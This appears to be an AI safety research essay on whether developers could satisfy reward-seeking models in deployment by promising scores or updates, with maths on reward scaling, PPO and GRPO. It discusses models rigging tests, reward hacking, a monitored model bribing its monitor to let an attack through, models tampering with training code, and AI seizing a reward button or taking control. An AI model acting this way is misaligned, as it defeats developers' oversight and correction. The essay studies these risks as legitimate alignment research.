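The promise may still change what this model does, by indicating how somebody would score its work. Suppose the prompt includes a message that every answer will get full marks unless the model undermines its developers. The conditioning model acts on what the message would mean in a training episode. If it believes the message, rigging the tests gains it nothing, and it can follow its preference for helping the user. If similar messages in training came with ordinary graders, it will expect an ordinary grader and rig the tests. For this model, then, the promise has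 to be true in training, so the developer would have to give the promised scores to some episodes that carry the message. Whether anybody records a score in deployment makes no difference to it.

Mallen thinks developers could redirect a reward-seeker without further training by describing a new scoring rule in a part of the prompt that it has learned to trust. He doubts they could lie to it freely once training is over, because he expects future models to keep learning during deployment, even if only from notes and shared context, and to discover the lies.

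Even if the non-conditioning model counts the promised number as reward, its wish for reward has shrunk to $q$ times its full strength. At a credence of 1%, the bonus of 0.3 is worth 0.003 to the model. In the example that hardly matters, because the model's preference for helping already leads it to repair the bug. But if its other motive were a slight wish for power, worth 0.1 to it whenever it undermines its developers, the bonus couldn't outweigh that, and the developer would have to offer something that serves the other motive. Honesty also lowers the payment's value, because $q$ falls as the developer explains more convincingly that nothing will be trained.

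Real models may fall between these two. Discussing tests that tempt a model to misbehave, Christiano warned in Ngo's thread that "you can't just give a high reward and assume that will motivate the system."

### When a model concludes that there is no reward

In May 2026, Mallen wrote about a model that has successfully pursued high reward throughout training and then gets striking evidence that there is no reward. For example, it might see that its own work has transformed its surroundings, and know that its developers don't train on deployment. The model could go on as if it were in training, fall back on its other drives, or start to think about what it wants. Redwood Research expects such reflection to be hard to predict, partly because a capable model would see that its answer could make an enormous difference to what happens next.

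When models reflect on what they want, some of the goals they settle on would spread more easily than others. A model that wants a high score on its current task has little reason to spread that goal, but one that settles on a long-term ambition gains by recruiting other instances through memory files, shared code or messages. Reflection might therefore have to go wrong only once for a bad goal to spread. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen accepts that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations, but he thinks current models are too incoherent over very long stretches of text for this process to get far yet.

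This is speculation, and Mallen lists it as needing research. He suggests deliberately training models to be fitness-seekers and observing how they respond to strong evidence that they aren't in training.

Training on deployment would mostly remove the puzzle, because the model would have a real reward to seek. Mallen expects such training to make satisfying the model less effective, though, and it would teach the model to evade its monitors. Paying the model without training might also make it more stable, since an explicit score gives it something definite to want, and Mallen lists instability among the problems that satisfying a model could perhaps reduce. But if the model asked, an honest developer would have to explain that the score isn't used for training. That explanation could be the striking evidence that prompts a model that had always understood reward as part of training to reflect.

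## Paying a model that values the reward number

Suppose a model values a high reward number whether or not the number ever changes its weights. In training, the 1 it earns exists in several forms at once, and in deployment a developer could supply one form without the others. Typing a 1 might therefore not pay the model, although this kind of model seems the easiest reward-seeker to pay.

### Four things the number could be

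When a model repairs a bug and the tests pass, its reward of 1 could mean any of the following:

- the log entry, a 1 that the training software writes to a database
- the verdict, which is the grader's act of judging the repair a success
- the update value, the 1 by which the training algorithm multiplies the gradient
- the score, meaning whatever the grading rule assigns to this output, whether or not anybody applies the rule

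The score is the least familiar of these. If a rule gives 1 to any program that passes ten tests, a correct program has a score of 1 as soon as someone writes it, even if nobody runs the tests or stores the result. In the same way, the rule "double it" assigns 6 to 3 whether or not anyone does the calculation.

In training, the result under the rule, the grader's verdict, the logged reward and the reward used in the update nearly always agree, because each is taken from the one before. Mallen's account of fitness-seekers for Redwood Research describes a case where they differ. A model finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used in the update. The tests still fail and the log still shows a low reward, but the update uses a high one. A model that wants a high update value would exploit the bug, while a model that wants any of the other three would gain nothing from it.

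Nobody has shown which of these four things real models track. The most relevant evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents about what its grader rewards, and gave the copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if the grader in the documents rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

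So o3 came to act more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. But when a grader rewards finished work, finishing the work also produces a high log entry, a high update value and a high score, so all four kinds of model would break the promise. Meinke, a researcher on that project, takes no position on how a reward-seeker thinks of reward. It might think about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number is in a particular memory location.

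### Delivering each one without training

A developer could pay a model that values the reward number by adding one line to a database. It has to be the right database, since a model that values the number in its training log may not treat an entry on a customer-service dashboard as payment. Anyone who can write to that log can also reverse the payment.

Giving a model a verdict on its work requires a grader. Running one after each task takes little compute, but an honest grader will sometimes judge the work poor, so the developer can't promise a high verdict in advance. The developer could instead tell the grader to give full marks for any acceptable conduct, but a model that wanted approval of its work might not value marks given that freely.

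The update value is the only one of the four that a developer can't deliver without calculating an update. A number isn't an update value unless an algorithm uses it, wherever it is written. If the model wants only the calculation, as in Mallen's main example for Redwood Research, the developer can discard the result. Mallen concedes that a model is unlikely to develop such a specific want naturally. A company that has promised its business customers not to train on their conversations might also find the practice awkward to explain.

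To reward a model with a score, the developer has to state before the work starts which scoring rule applies. Once the output exists, that rule determines its score, and the developer has nothing left to do.

The differences matter when something goes wrong. In every hypothetical row below except the third, where nobody grades the work, a grader has judged that the work deserves a 1.

| What happens | Log entry | Verdict | Update value | Score |
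|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone later edits the log from 1 to 0 | Lost | Unaffected | Unaffected if the update has already run | Unaffected |
| The software records the 1 as a 0 by mistake | Not delivered | Delivered | Not delivered if the algorithm reads the log | Delivered |
| The developer writes "your reward is 1" in the prompt and does nothing more | Not delivered | Not delivered | Not delivered | Delivered, if the statement sets the rule |
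| Someone first enters the 1 in the log a year later | Delivered late | Delivered a year earlier | Not delivered unless an update then uses it | Delivered a year earlier |

The log entries in the first and last rows also depend on when the model wants the log to show a 1. If it cares only about the log at the end of the episode, a later edit doesn't matter to it, and an entry made later has no value to it. If it wants the log to show a 1 permanently, the developer has to protect the entry for as long as the database exists. Woodruff and Mallen suggest retroactively changing some logged rewards during training to favour models that care only about reward at the time.

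### Grades and the developer's word

In their spillway proposal for Redwood Research, Woodruff and Mallen choose the score as what a model should want. They admit that a score with no physical existence seems unnatural, and compare it to a student's grades. If a teacher records a grade too low by mistake, some students still take pride in having done everything the teacher was looking for. A passage they drafted for a model's guidelines adds that a student has earned the grade the rubric gives their work, even if the gradebook is lost.

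Under the proposal, payment in deployment would depend only on what the developer asserts, not on access to a particular database. A model that wanted log entries would have a reason to get into the log, and an outsider who got in first could bribe it. Under the draft guidelines, the model should disregard anyone other than the developer who offers to score it or tampers with its logged rewards.

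The drawback is that a promise about the score is hard to test. In training, a developer's statement of the scoring rule can be checked against the reward the software then calculates. In deployment, the software may not calculate a reward at all. Woodruff and Mallen would therefore train the model to believe its developers about scoring, and their draft deployment prompt also lets the model read its scoring function, which returns the maximum whatever the model does. But the same prompt guarantees a high score "as long as you faithfully attempt to complete the tasks we request". A model that read the function would see that this condition makes no difference. Because the score is unconditional, it may remove a reason to cheat but doesn't reward honesty.

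A developer could make reward a payment by writing a rule that returns 0 for undermining people's control. In principle, this is better than a conditional log entry. Developers withhold a log entry only when they catch the model, but the rule assigns 0 even to sabotage that nobody notices, just as a rubric doesn't give a copied essay an A even if the teacher misses the copying. In practice, models learn from test suites and reward models that have blind spots. If a model got its rewards by rigging weak tests, the rule it was trained on assigns a 1 to rigged tests. Woodruff and Mallen also worry that giving the maximum only for benign behaviour might lead a model to make everything it does look benign.

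### Why a 1 has no size by itself

Any of the four numbers also needs a scale. Suppose each episode brings a single reward $r$ at the end, and the developer replaces it with $a \times r + b$, where $a$ is above 0. The expected reward of any policy $\pi$ (a way of behaving) changes in the same manner:

$$E_\pi[a\,r + b] = a\,E_\pi[r] + b$$

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which policy has the higher expected reward. If honest repairs average 0.8 and rigged tests average 0.9, then multiplying by 10 and subtracting 3 gives 5 and 6. Subtracting 1 from the original rewards gives −0.2 and −0.1, so rigging still has the higher average, though both are negative. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in for the true reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never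 lower the expected true reward. A true reward rescaled in this way is always unhackable, and few other stand-ins are.

It matters here that the software gives only one reward per episode. If it gave a reward at every step, the constant $b$ would be added each time. An extra 1 per step would add 10 to the total for a ten-step episode but only 2 for a two-step episode, so a model could gain by taking more steps.

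Since rescaling changes nothing about which behaviour is best, a promised 1 has a value only by comparison with the other rewards a model could get. Mallen's procedure for finding a model's price uses two fixed points. One is a neutral outcome, which the model gets if the developers catch it misbehaving, such as the average reward over the last 10,000 steps of training. The other is the best thing the developers can cheaply offer. Call the neutral reward $n$ and the best one $m$. If the model values reward in proportion to its size, a promised reward $r$ is worth

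$$u(r) = \frac{r - n}{m - n}$$

which is 0 for the neutral outcome and 1 for the best. Rescaling every reward leaves $u$ unchanged, because $a$ and $b$ cancel. The same promise of 1 then has very different values for models with different training histories:

| Range of rewards in training | Average ($n$) | Highest ($m$) | Value of a promised 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
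| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 6 | 10 | −1.25 |

The first two models would get everything they want. The third would get nothing, and the fourth would be better off being caught. To give the fourth model a payment worth 0.99, the developer would have to promise 6 + 0.99 × 4 = 9.96.

The formula simplifies how real models value reward. Mallen notes that some training algorithms limit how far one update can shift the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Past that limit, a higher reward brings no extra reinforcement, so a model might learn to place little value on very high rewards. His procedure allows for this because it relies on the model's choices between a sure payment and a gamble. It also allows for different scales on different kinds of task. Mallen suggests finding the right payment separately for chat and coding, and rechecking it periodically.

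A model never reads its rewards in training, so it may also have learned which behaviour scores better without learning that the maximum score was 1 rather than 10. Promising "the maximum score" avoids this problem because the promise holds on any scale. Woodruff and Mallen would also normalise all training rewards so that 1 is the highest attainable, and tell the model so. They want the model to value nothing above 1 more than 1 itself, which would also stop a stranger from outbidding the developer with an offer of 1,000.

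*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations*, which tried to teach a Llama model to want such a score, raises another possibility. The developer could guarantee a score of at least 0.99 and let the quality of the work decide the rest. In the terms used above, $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.99, so a model that wants only a high score ranks its options as before and is just as willing to rig the tests. Mallen accepts this for a pure reward-seeker. The guarantee helps only if the model also wants something besides a high score.

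The model in the earlier example gets 1 for rigging the tests and 0.8 for an honest repair, and it values helping its user at 0.1. Without the guarantee, it rigs the tests. With the guarantee, it compares 1 with 0.998 + 0.1 = 1.098 and repairs the bug. This choice depends on the model keeping the scale it learned in training. If it instead judged each offer relative to the range available, the last 0.01 would matter as much as the whole range did before, and it would rig the tests again. Mallen worries about a similar effect he calls hedonic adaptation. If developers train a satisfied model to work harder, cheap payments may stop satisfying it.

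### Cheap to pay, hard to define

Of the things a fitness-seeker could want, the reward number is probably the easiest to supply, because none of its four forms requires changing the deployed weights.

Ngo objects that reward may have no clear meaning once training is over. Højmark and colleagues likewise say that the approval a reward-seeker has been tracking is undefined when no grader is present. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same project, describes a model that learns to behave well because its grader likes good behaviour, and notes that this behaviour might not carry over to work with no clear grader. Mallen thinks that concepts like reward are less likely to stay central to the thinking of more powerful AIs, because they fit many situations badly. Meinke describes a more reassuring outcome, in which the model considers what a good reward model would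 reward if there were one. That model might behave well, but a reward of 1 from the developer would play no part in its behaviour.

Much of this objection concerns the lack of a grader, which a developer can provide. The developer also doesn't need to know which of the four forms the model values. In training, the log entry, the verdict and the update value all follow from the grading rule. A developer can therefore supply all four forms by changing the rule, telling the model, running the grader, logging the result, and calculating an update that is then discarded. Supplying them separately is riskier, because if the developer logs a 1 when the grader's actual verdict is 0.4, a model that values the verdict receives only 0.4.

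High reward under a new rule would not work as payment for a model that wants whatever its original graders would have given, because the new rule doesn't change what those graders would assign. Only work they would have scored highly can satisfy the model, including work that fools them. Developers could test for this preference by offering the model real choices, such as between an answer that earns a high mark under the new rule and one that earns a high mark under the old rule.

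### A cube instead of a number

The forum post that suggested making an AI want a tungsten cube on Dario Amodei's desk presents this as a clearer target than reward, because it is less "philosophically messy" to work out what a situation is worth to an AI that wants the cube. If a developer states in a prompt that the cube is on the desk, the statement is true or false whether or not any training follows, and a mistaken log entry doesn't change where the cube is. Under the post's formula, a cube that arrives after a year and then stays forever is worth about 3.4, compared with 4.3 for one that is there from the start. The post adds that developers wouldn't have to worry about how satisfying this preference affects training and deployment.

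The cube is a worse payment than a score, though, because every instance wants the cube on the same desk. Mallen illustrates the general problem with an AI that wants its weights stored permanently. Developers can't honestly test different payments on different tasks, because in the end they either store the weights or they don't. Taking the cube away because one instance misbehaved would also punish all the others. Since half the cube's value comes after the first three years, each instance would also care who controls the office long after its own task was over, while a model that wants a score on its current task would not.

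In principle, developers could pay an AI after each task by pressing a button that it wants pressed. *Reward button alignment* describes connecting the reward function of a hypothetical brain-like AI, not a language model, to a button on a wall. This would generally produce an AI that wants people to press the button, much as a few doses of an addictive drug leave a person wanting more. But the button works by changing a number in a computer through a wire, and a sufficiently clever AI might come to care about the wire or the number instead.

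The cube post also raises an objection to its own suggestion. It says that AIs will crave reward anyway and that reward is easier to make an AI crave than a cube, so developers might do better to strengthen the craving for reward than to add a second one. Its author guesses that this objection is decisive, but wants a clearer idea of what would go wrong. One likely problem is that developers would have two wants to satisfy, and the cube wouldn't settle what the model means by reward.

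## Paying a model that values reinforcement of its weights

A model could care more about the effect its score has in training than about the score itself. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, and a model might want the action it is taking now to become more likely in future. A developer can't satisfy this want by logging a score of 1, because a log entry doesn't make the action more likely. The payment has to include a training update, and in deployment the developer must decide what to do with the updated weights.

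### Return on a single action

Mallen's account of fitness-seekers for Redwood Research includes a narrow version of this motive, which he calls return-on-the-action seeking. Such a model cares only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted total of the rewards from that point on. Suppose an episode has three actions, the only reward is a 1 after the last, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The returns on the three actions are then 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the same reward reinforces the first action less than the last.

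Training could favour this motive because an action's return determines how strongly the update reinforces it. Mallen doesn't think the model would have to reason about return before every action, since it could act on habits that tend to bring high return. He finds the motive less plausible if each action is a single token, which leaves little room for calculation.

A model that cares only about its current action would find it hard to take what it wants by force, because nobody can seize a training system in one action. It could cooperate across several actions, but once it controlled the rewards, it would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier ones. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, since the model would give up almost nothing by rewarding them, and a slight inclination to do so would be enough.

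Reinforcement is the result of a weight update that takes return as an input. The two usually rise together in training, but a developer paying a deployed model can supply one without the other.

### Alex and the discarded update

Mallen's example in the Redwood Research proposal uses Alex, the model in Cotra's takeover story. In that story, developers train against the misbehaviour they catch, and each round produces a version of Alex that is better at not getting caught. In Mallen's version, they promise to satisfy any of Alex's wants that are easy to satisfy, ask what those are, and run experiments to check. They find that Alex wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of ending in a reward of 0. More precisely, Alex wants the developers to compute an update using a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether they deploy the updated weights.

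So unless the developers have caught Alex undermining them, they compute the update after each task but don't apply it to the deployed model. As with other payments the developers can easily provide, Alex then has reason to cooperate unless it thinks it is more likely to succeed in seizing control than the developers are to keep paying.

Mallen calls this motive "implausibly specific" and invites readers to substitute another want that is easy to satisfy. Training gives a model little reason to care only about the calculation of an update, because the software also applied the updates that shaped it. Alex also doesn't want reinforcement in the strict sense, since a discarded update is only a list of proposed changes to the weights and makes no output more likely. A model that wanted its action to become more likely would get nothing from the arrangement.

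The method doesn't change the deployed model's behaviour, but it makes the model more expensive to run. In a footnote to the Redwood Research proposal, Mallen estimates that computing gradients on all outputs would add about 70% to the cost, though he doesn't show the calculation. He thinks this may not matter for some important work, such as research in which the model spends much of its time waiting for experiments to finish or for people to reply. Paying the model for only a sample of tasks wouldn't help much with a model like Alex, because a 10% chance of an update is worth only a tenth as much to it as a certain one.

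### Updating a copy that nobody runs

To make the action more likely somewhere, the developer can apply the update to a copy of the weights and never run the copy. Suppose that one weight sets the chance of giving answer A rather than answer B, the chance is now 50%, and the step size is 1. If an instance gives answer A and receives a reward of 1, the chance of A in the copy rises to about 62%. In the deployed model it stays at 50%. (The reward also has to beat any comparison value that the algorithm subtracts, or there may be no update to apply.)

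The developer can't use one copy to pay every instance, because a later reward can cancel an earlier one. If the next instance gives answer B and the developer rewards it with a 1 in the same copy, the chance of A falls to about 47%, lower than before anyone was paid. Starting from the deployed weights each time avoids this but requires a new copy for every task. For a model that wants its weights stored, Mallen similarly suggests making small updates for each task, so that each has its own set of weights to preserve. He also points out that the training can be as strange as the model likes, even if it produces a "garbled model", provided that the developer doesn't deploy the result.

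An update to a copy never reaches the instance that did the work, but neither does an update in ordinary training. Version 100 of the weights produces an answer, the instance finishes, and the software calculates version 101 only afterward. Whether the software then overwrites version 100 or saves version 101 on a different disk makes no difference to that instance. If the later change counts as reinforcement in training, the same change should count when it is made to a copy.

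The difference is that in training, version 101 produces the next batch of answers, so A actually appears more often. The copy's 62% only describes what would happen if somebody ran it. A model that objects to this wants the updated weights to be used, and Mallen expects that preference to be much more expensive to satisfy, at least if the model cares about the company's most important work.

The objection may also depend on what the model thinks of as itself. A reward-seeker that looks beyond its own episode might identify with every instance that shares its weights or, as Woodruff and Mallen suggest in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026), with every model called Claude. If it identifies with every Claude, a payment to the copy could satisfy it, because the copy is still a Claude. A model that identified with its exact weights would not see the copy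 as itself, because the copy's weights are different. But every training update also produced a model with different weights, so it is hard to see how such a model could want reinforcement for itself at all.

### Keeping the transcript and training later

The developer could also store the transcript, which takes up far less space than a set of weights, and calculate the update months later, when computers are idle. But the developer may be using a different model by the time it calculates the update. Training the new model on the old transcript makes the action more likely in weights that never produced it. If the recipient wants a change to the weights that produced the action, the developer has to archive those too.

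A model may not value an update that comes so late. Mallen expects many fitness-seekers not to care what happens years later, because their success in training depended on more immediate consequences. Like Cotra, he notes in his later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, that retroactive training can teach them to care. A model that learned to fear late punishment in this way might also value late payment.

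Keeping the transcript also lets others reward the model. Anyone who later controls the transcript and the weights can run the update, so a rival can offer the same reward as the developer in exchange for help taking control. Mallen gives the example of a model that monitors another model's work. The monitored model could argue that, once it has taken over, it will reward the monitor for letting its attack through. He suggests that the monitoring software not keep the monitor's transcripts, which would rule out training on them later. Developers could still correct the monitor's mistakes by running it again on the same input and training on the new answers. However, deleting transcripts also prevents the developer from fulfilling a promise of delayed reinforcement.

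### Updating the model in use

Applying the update to the deployed weights is reinforcement by any standard. This takes about as much computation as making an update and discarding it, but the payment changes the product. If the developer promises a reward of 1 for everything except sabotage, a careless answer is reinforced as much as a careful one. In the example above, the chance of answer A rises to 62% whether or not A was correct.

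If the developer lowers the reward for poor work, the training improves but the model no longer gets what it wants. Mallen acknowledges that when a model wants something from the training process itself, it may be impossible both to satisfy it and to train it to be more useful. The developer can instead copy the model, give one set of weights the training the model wants, and do the useful training on the other.

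Updating the deployed model regularly carries further risks. If the developer rewards each action according to its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model may come to treat the deployment as a single episode. It would then pursue a common aim across actions it would otherwise have chosen for their separate rewards, and might coordinate them against the developer's controls. A model that wants reinforcement also has a motive to tamper with its weights to reinforce its own patterns of behaviour. Mallen expects future models to maintain much of their company's code, including the software that trains them, and thinks it might be hard to stop such a model from subtly tampering in this way.

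A compromise is to train on a small random sample of deployment episodes. The developer could use the same prompt in training and deployment, stating truthfully that the episode might be used for training. Mallen suggests such a prompt to keep training and deployment alike without deceiving the model, rather than to pay it. How much the possible update is worth to the model as payment depends on whether the model conditions on being in training. If one episode in a thousand leads to an update, a model that conditions on being in training values the update in full, while one that doesn't values it at about a thousandth of that.

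### How clipping limits what reward can buy

The limit of about 20% on how far one update can shift an action's probability comes from training methods such as proximal policy optimization, or PPO. For each action, PPO adjusts the weights to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any $\rho$ above 1.2 with 1.2 and any $\rho$ below 0.8 with 0.8. When the advantage is positive, the expression stops growing once $\rho$ reaches 1.2, and the gradient for that action falls to zero. An answer with a probability of 10% therefore rises to roughly 12%, whether its advantage is 2 or 200.

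A model that values return and a model that values reinforcement would choose differently here. Suppose, for simplicity, that each point of advantage raises an action's probability by 10% of its current value, up to the 20% limit.

| Offer | Expected advantage | Expected rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 2 | 20% |
| A 50% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 5 | 10% |
| A 50% chance of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 500 | 10% |

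A model that values return in proportion to its size prefers either gamble to the certain 2, but a model that values reinforcement takes the 2 because no single update can give it more. The second model is therefore easier to pay, and a stranger can't outbid the developer just by offering it a bigger number. Mallen argues that clipping would favour models that don't chase extreme returns.

The limit applies to each round, so anyone who controls training can get past it by repeating the update. Ten rounds at the limit would raise a probability of 10% to about 62%. A developer offering one update could lose to a rival who credibly offered ten.

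Reinforcement also shrinks as a behaviour becomes more likely. In the one-weight example, a reward of 1 moves the weight by 0.5 when the chance of answer A is 50%, but by only 0.01 when the chance is 99%. If a model already behaves well almost every time, an update can hardly make good behaviour more likely, however high the reward. The exact wording of a long answer is always improbable, though, so an update can still make that wording much more likely. Nobody knows whether a model that values reinforcement would care about its wording or its conduct.

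### The reward button

A fixed language model keeps whatever wants it had when training stopped. The brain-like AI in Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* keeps learning as long as it runs. It chooses plans using a value function, a learned estimate of how good each plan is. When somebody presses a button on the wall, the AI receives reward, and its value function changes to rate plans that lead to a press more highly.

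Byrnes would start with a few button presses once the AI understood the world well, and show it live video of each one so that it saw the press just before the reward. He would also turn off competing drives such as curiosity. He thinks a few presses would be enough, just as one delicious meal is enough to make a person plan a return to the restaurant. Then the AI could work for pay. In his example, the AI gets a bank account holding $100,000, and Byrnes promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, he would wait a year before pressing, to check for law-breaking and "other funny business".

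Each press of the button pays for the finished job and trains the AI to want the next press, so the developer can't do one without the other. A disconnected button would probably stop working as payment. A commenter suggested that the AI might end up wanting something that merely resembled a press. Byrnes replied that the commenter was thinking of systems that are trained and then deployed. An AI that keeps learning might chase other red buttons for a while, but it would find them disappointing and learn that only the real one matters. A disconnected button should disappoint it in the same way. An inert button would be enough for an AI whose goals never change, and Byrnes quotes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines a button made of Play-Doh. A language model with fixed weights is closer to Bostrom's AI in this respect, so if a discarded update ever satisfied it, such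 updates could go on satisfying it indefinitely.

Byrnes's AI, though, wants the button press rather than the reinforcement of its weights. He compares this to hunger: eating triggers reward in the brain, but a hungry person wants food. If the developer hid the button and sent the reward right after a well-written email, with no sign that it was coming, Byrnes thinks the AI would find sending good emails satisfying. The reward would still train the AI, but it would no longer be a payment the AI was working for.

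Separating payment from training would mean switching off the learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers this as a way to stop an AI from learning to game its rewards. The simplest method, which he thinks is too crude to work, is to set the learning rate for the AI's desires to zero after a certain time.

He calls the button a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable AI would seize it. The button also works against the idea of satisfying a want so that it stops driving behaviour, because each early press makes the AI want the next one more, at least until its value function has caught up with the reward.

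## Why uniformly high reward gives no training signal

Byrnes's button stops changing what the AI wants once its value function has learned to expect the presses. The methods that train language models have a similar property, often in a stronger form. If every output gets the same reward, the most common of these methods compute no update from it, whether the reward is 0, 1 or 1,000. Even if a developer gave a deployed model the maximum reward for every output and then ran a real training step on those rewards, the step would have no effect.

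### Rewarding everything equally

Take a prompt with two possible outputs. The model produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and one weight sets the split. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A. For B it is −0.8, because making B more likely means turning the weight the other way. Now give every output a reward of 1, with a step size of 1 and nothing subtracted. When the model produces A, the weight rises by 0.2. When it produces B, the weight falls by 0.8. The average change is

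$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0$$

A reward of 100 would make both steps a hundred times larger, and they would still cancel.

The same thing happens with any number of outputs and any constant reward $c$. A probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm is just the gradient of the probability, so

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = c\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

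The probabilities of a model's possible outputs always add up to 1, so raising one means lowering at least one other. No change to the weights can therefore make every output more likely.

Individual updates can be large even when they average zero. If the model produces B, the chance of B rises from 20% to about 36%. If it produces A, the chance of A rises from 80% to about 83%. The rarer output gets a larger update, which makes up for its being produced less often. An instance that produces B does get its output reinforced, but later instances that produce A tend to undo the gain, so the weight wanders without a preferred direction.

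### Subtracting a baseline

This wandering is a nuisance for developers, because it drowns out the information in rewards that do differ. Most methods reduce it by subtracting a comparison value, called the baseline, from each reward. What remains is the advantage:

$$A = r - b$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the output makes individual updates vary less but leaves the average update unchanged, because a constant reward contributes nothing to it. In the example, a baseline of 0.9 leaves an advantage of 0.1 and shrinks the two steps to 0.02 and −0.08. With a baseline of 1, both steps are 0.

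A uniform reward affects individual outputs only to the extent that it differs from the baseline. Developers want a baseline that predicts the reward a model usually gets, and a uniform reward is the easiest to predict.

### Eight answers to one question

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a model learned to solve maths problems by answering each one 64 times. A grader scores every answer in the group, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

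$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with its peers. These are four possible groups of eight:

| Rewards in the group | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Advantage of each equal answer | Advantage of the odd one out |
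|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 1s | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Seven 1s and a 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven 1s and a 0.99 | 0.99875 | 0.0033 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven −1s and a −0.9 | −0.9875 | 0.033 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

Strictly, the first row requires dividing 0 by 0. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant to $\sigma$ or by setting the advantage to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute no gradient when all answers receive the same reward, whatever its value.

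*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) gives a general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction $\rho$ of the answers is right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$. So the more common right answers are, the less each one is reinforced. A single right answer among eight gets +2.65, while each of 63 right answers among 64 gets about +0.13.

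In the last row all eight answers failed, and GRPO strongly reinforces the one that failed least. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this as a flaw, because an answer a grader has marked as a failure should never get a positive advantage. A high reward is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for paying a model in reinforcement.

The weights may still move a little when every advantage is 0. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty remains when the advantages are 0. Optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, also carry momentum from earlier steps. Neither movement depends on the reward for the current output, so neither would count as reinforcement of that output.

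### Full marks plus a small bonus

The third row of the table matters most for Mallen's proposal, because there 0.99 of the reward is guaranteed and only the last 0.01 depends on the quality of the work. Subtracting the mean removes the guarantee, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the last 0.01 back up to the size it had when rewards ran from 0 to 1. In the table, an answer that misses out on 0.01 is penalized as much as one that misses out on 1, so all of the reinforcement comes from the 0.01 bonus.

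*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the first half of this claim, that a constant added to every reward in a group cancels, for rewards of 0 and 1. The second half depends on how the software handles $\sigma$. If the software adds 0.0001 to $\sigma$, the advantages in the third row become +0.37 and −2.57. The formula in *OR Else* (2026) instead sets a minimum for $\sigma$, and a minimum of 0.1 would shrink them to +0.0125 and −0.0875.

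Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, skip the division, so the advantages are only +0.00125 and −0.00875. Even advantages this small may have a large effect on training, because AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that when GRPO and its variants use AdamW, multiplying all rewards by the same factor leaves the course of training unchanged, as long as there is no drift penalty and the gradients aren't tiny. If every task came with the same guarantee and the same small bonus, the bonus could therefore train the model as hard as the full range of rewards did before. If only some tasks did, their updates would be about a hundred times weaker than those from the other tasks.

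A developer can therefore pay generously without giving up training, but the payment doesn't weaken the pressure towards reward hacking. Suppose honest repairs get 0.99 and rigged tests get 1. A model that is content with 0.99 may not rig the tests, but whenever an instance does, GRPO reinforces the rigging as strongly as if the honest repairs had scored 0.

A rule that gives full marks to every answer except those that undermine the developers works the same way. If graders catch one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. If they catch none, there is no update, so all the training signal comes from groups in which graders catch an answer. In those groups, an undermining answer that graders miss gets the same +0.38 as the honest ones.

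### A learned estimate that catches up

PPO, which limits each update as described earlier, usually gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. Suppose the value model predicts 0.6 on a certain kind of task, and the developer starts giving every output a reward of 1. The advantage is 0.4 at first, so the update reinforces whatever the model happened to produce. As the value model trains on the new rewards, its prediction rises toward 1. If the gap halves each round, the advantage falls to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and by the eighth round it is about 0.003, so a reward of 1 then has almost no effect on the model.

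Even in the first round, the reward doesn't favour any particular behaviour. In the example with outputs A and B, an advantage of 0.4 moves the weight by 0.08 after A and by −0.32 after B, and the average, weighted by how often each output comes up, is again zero. Instances get some reinforcement for a while, but for whichever outputs they produce.

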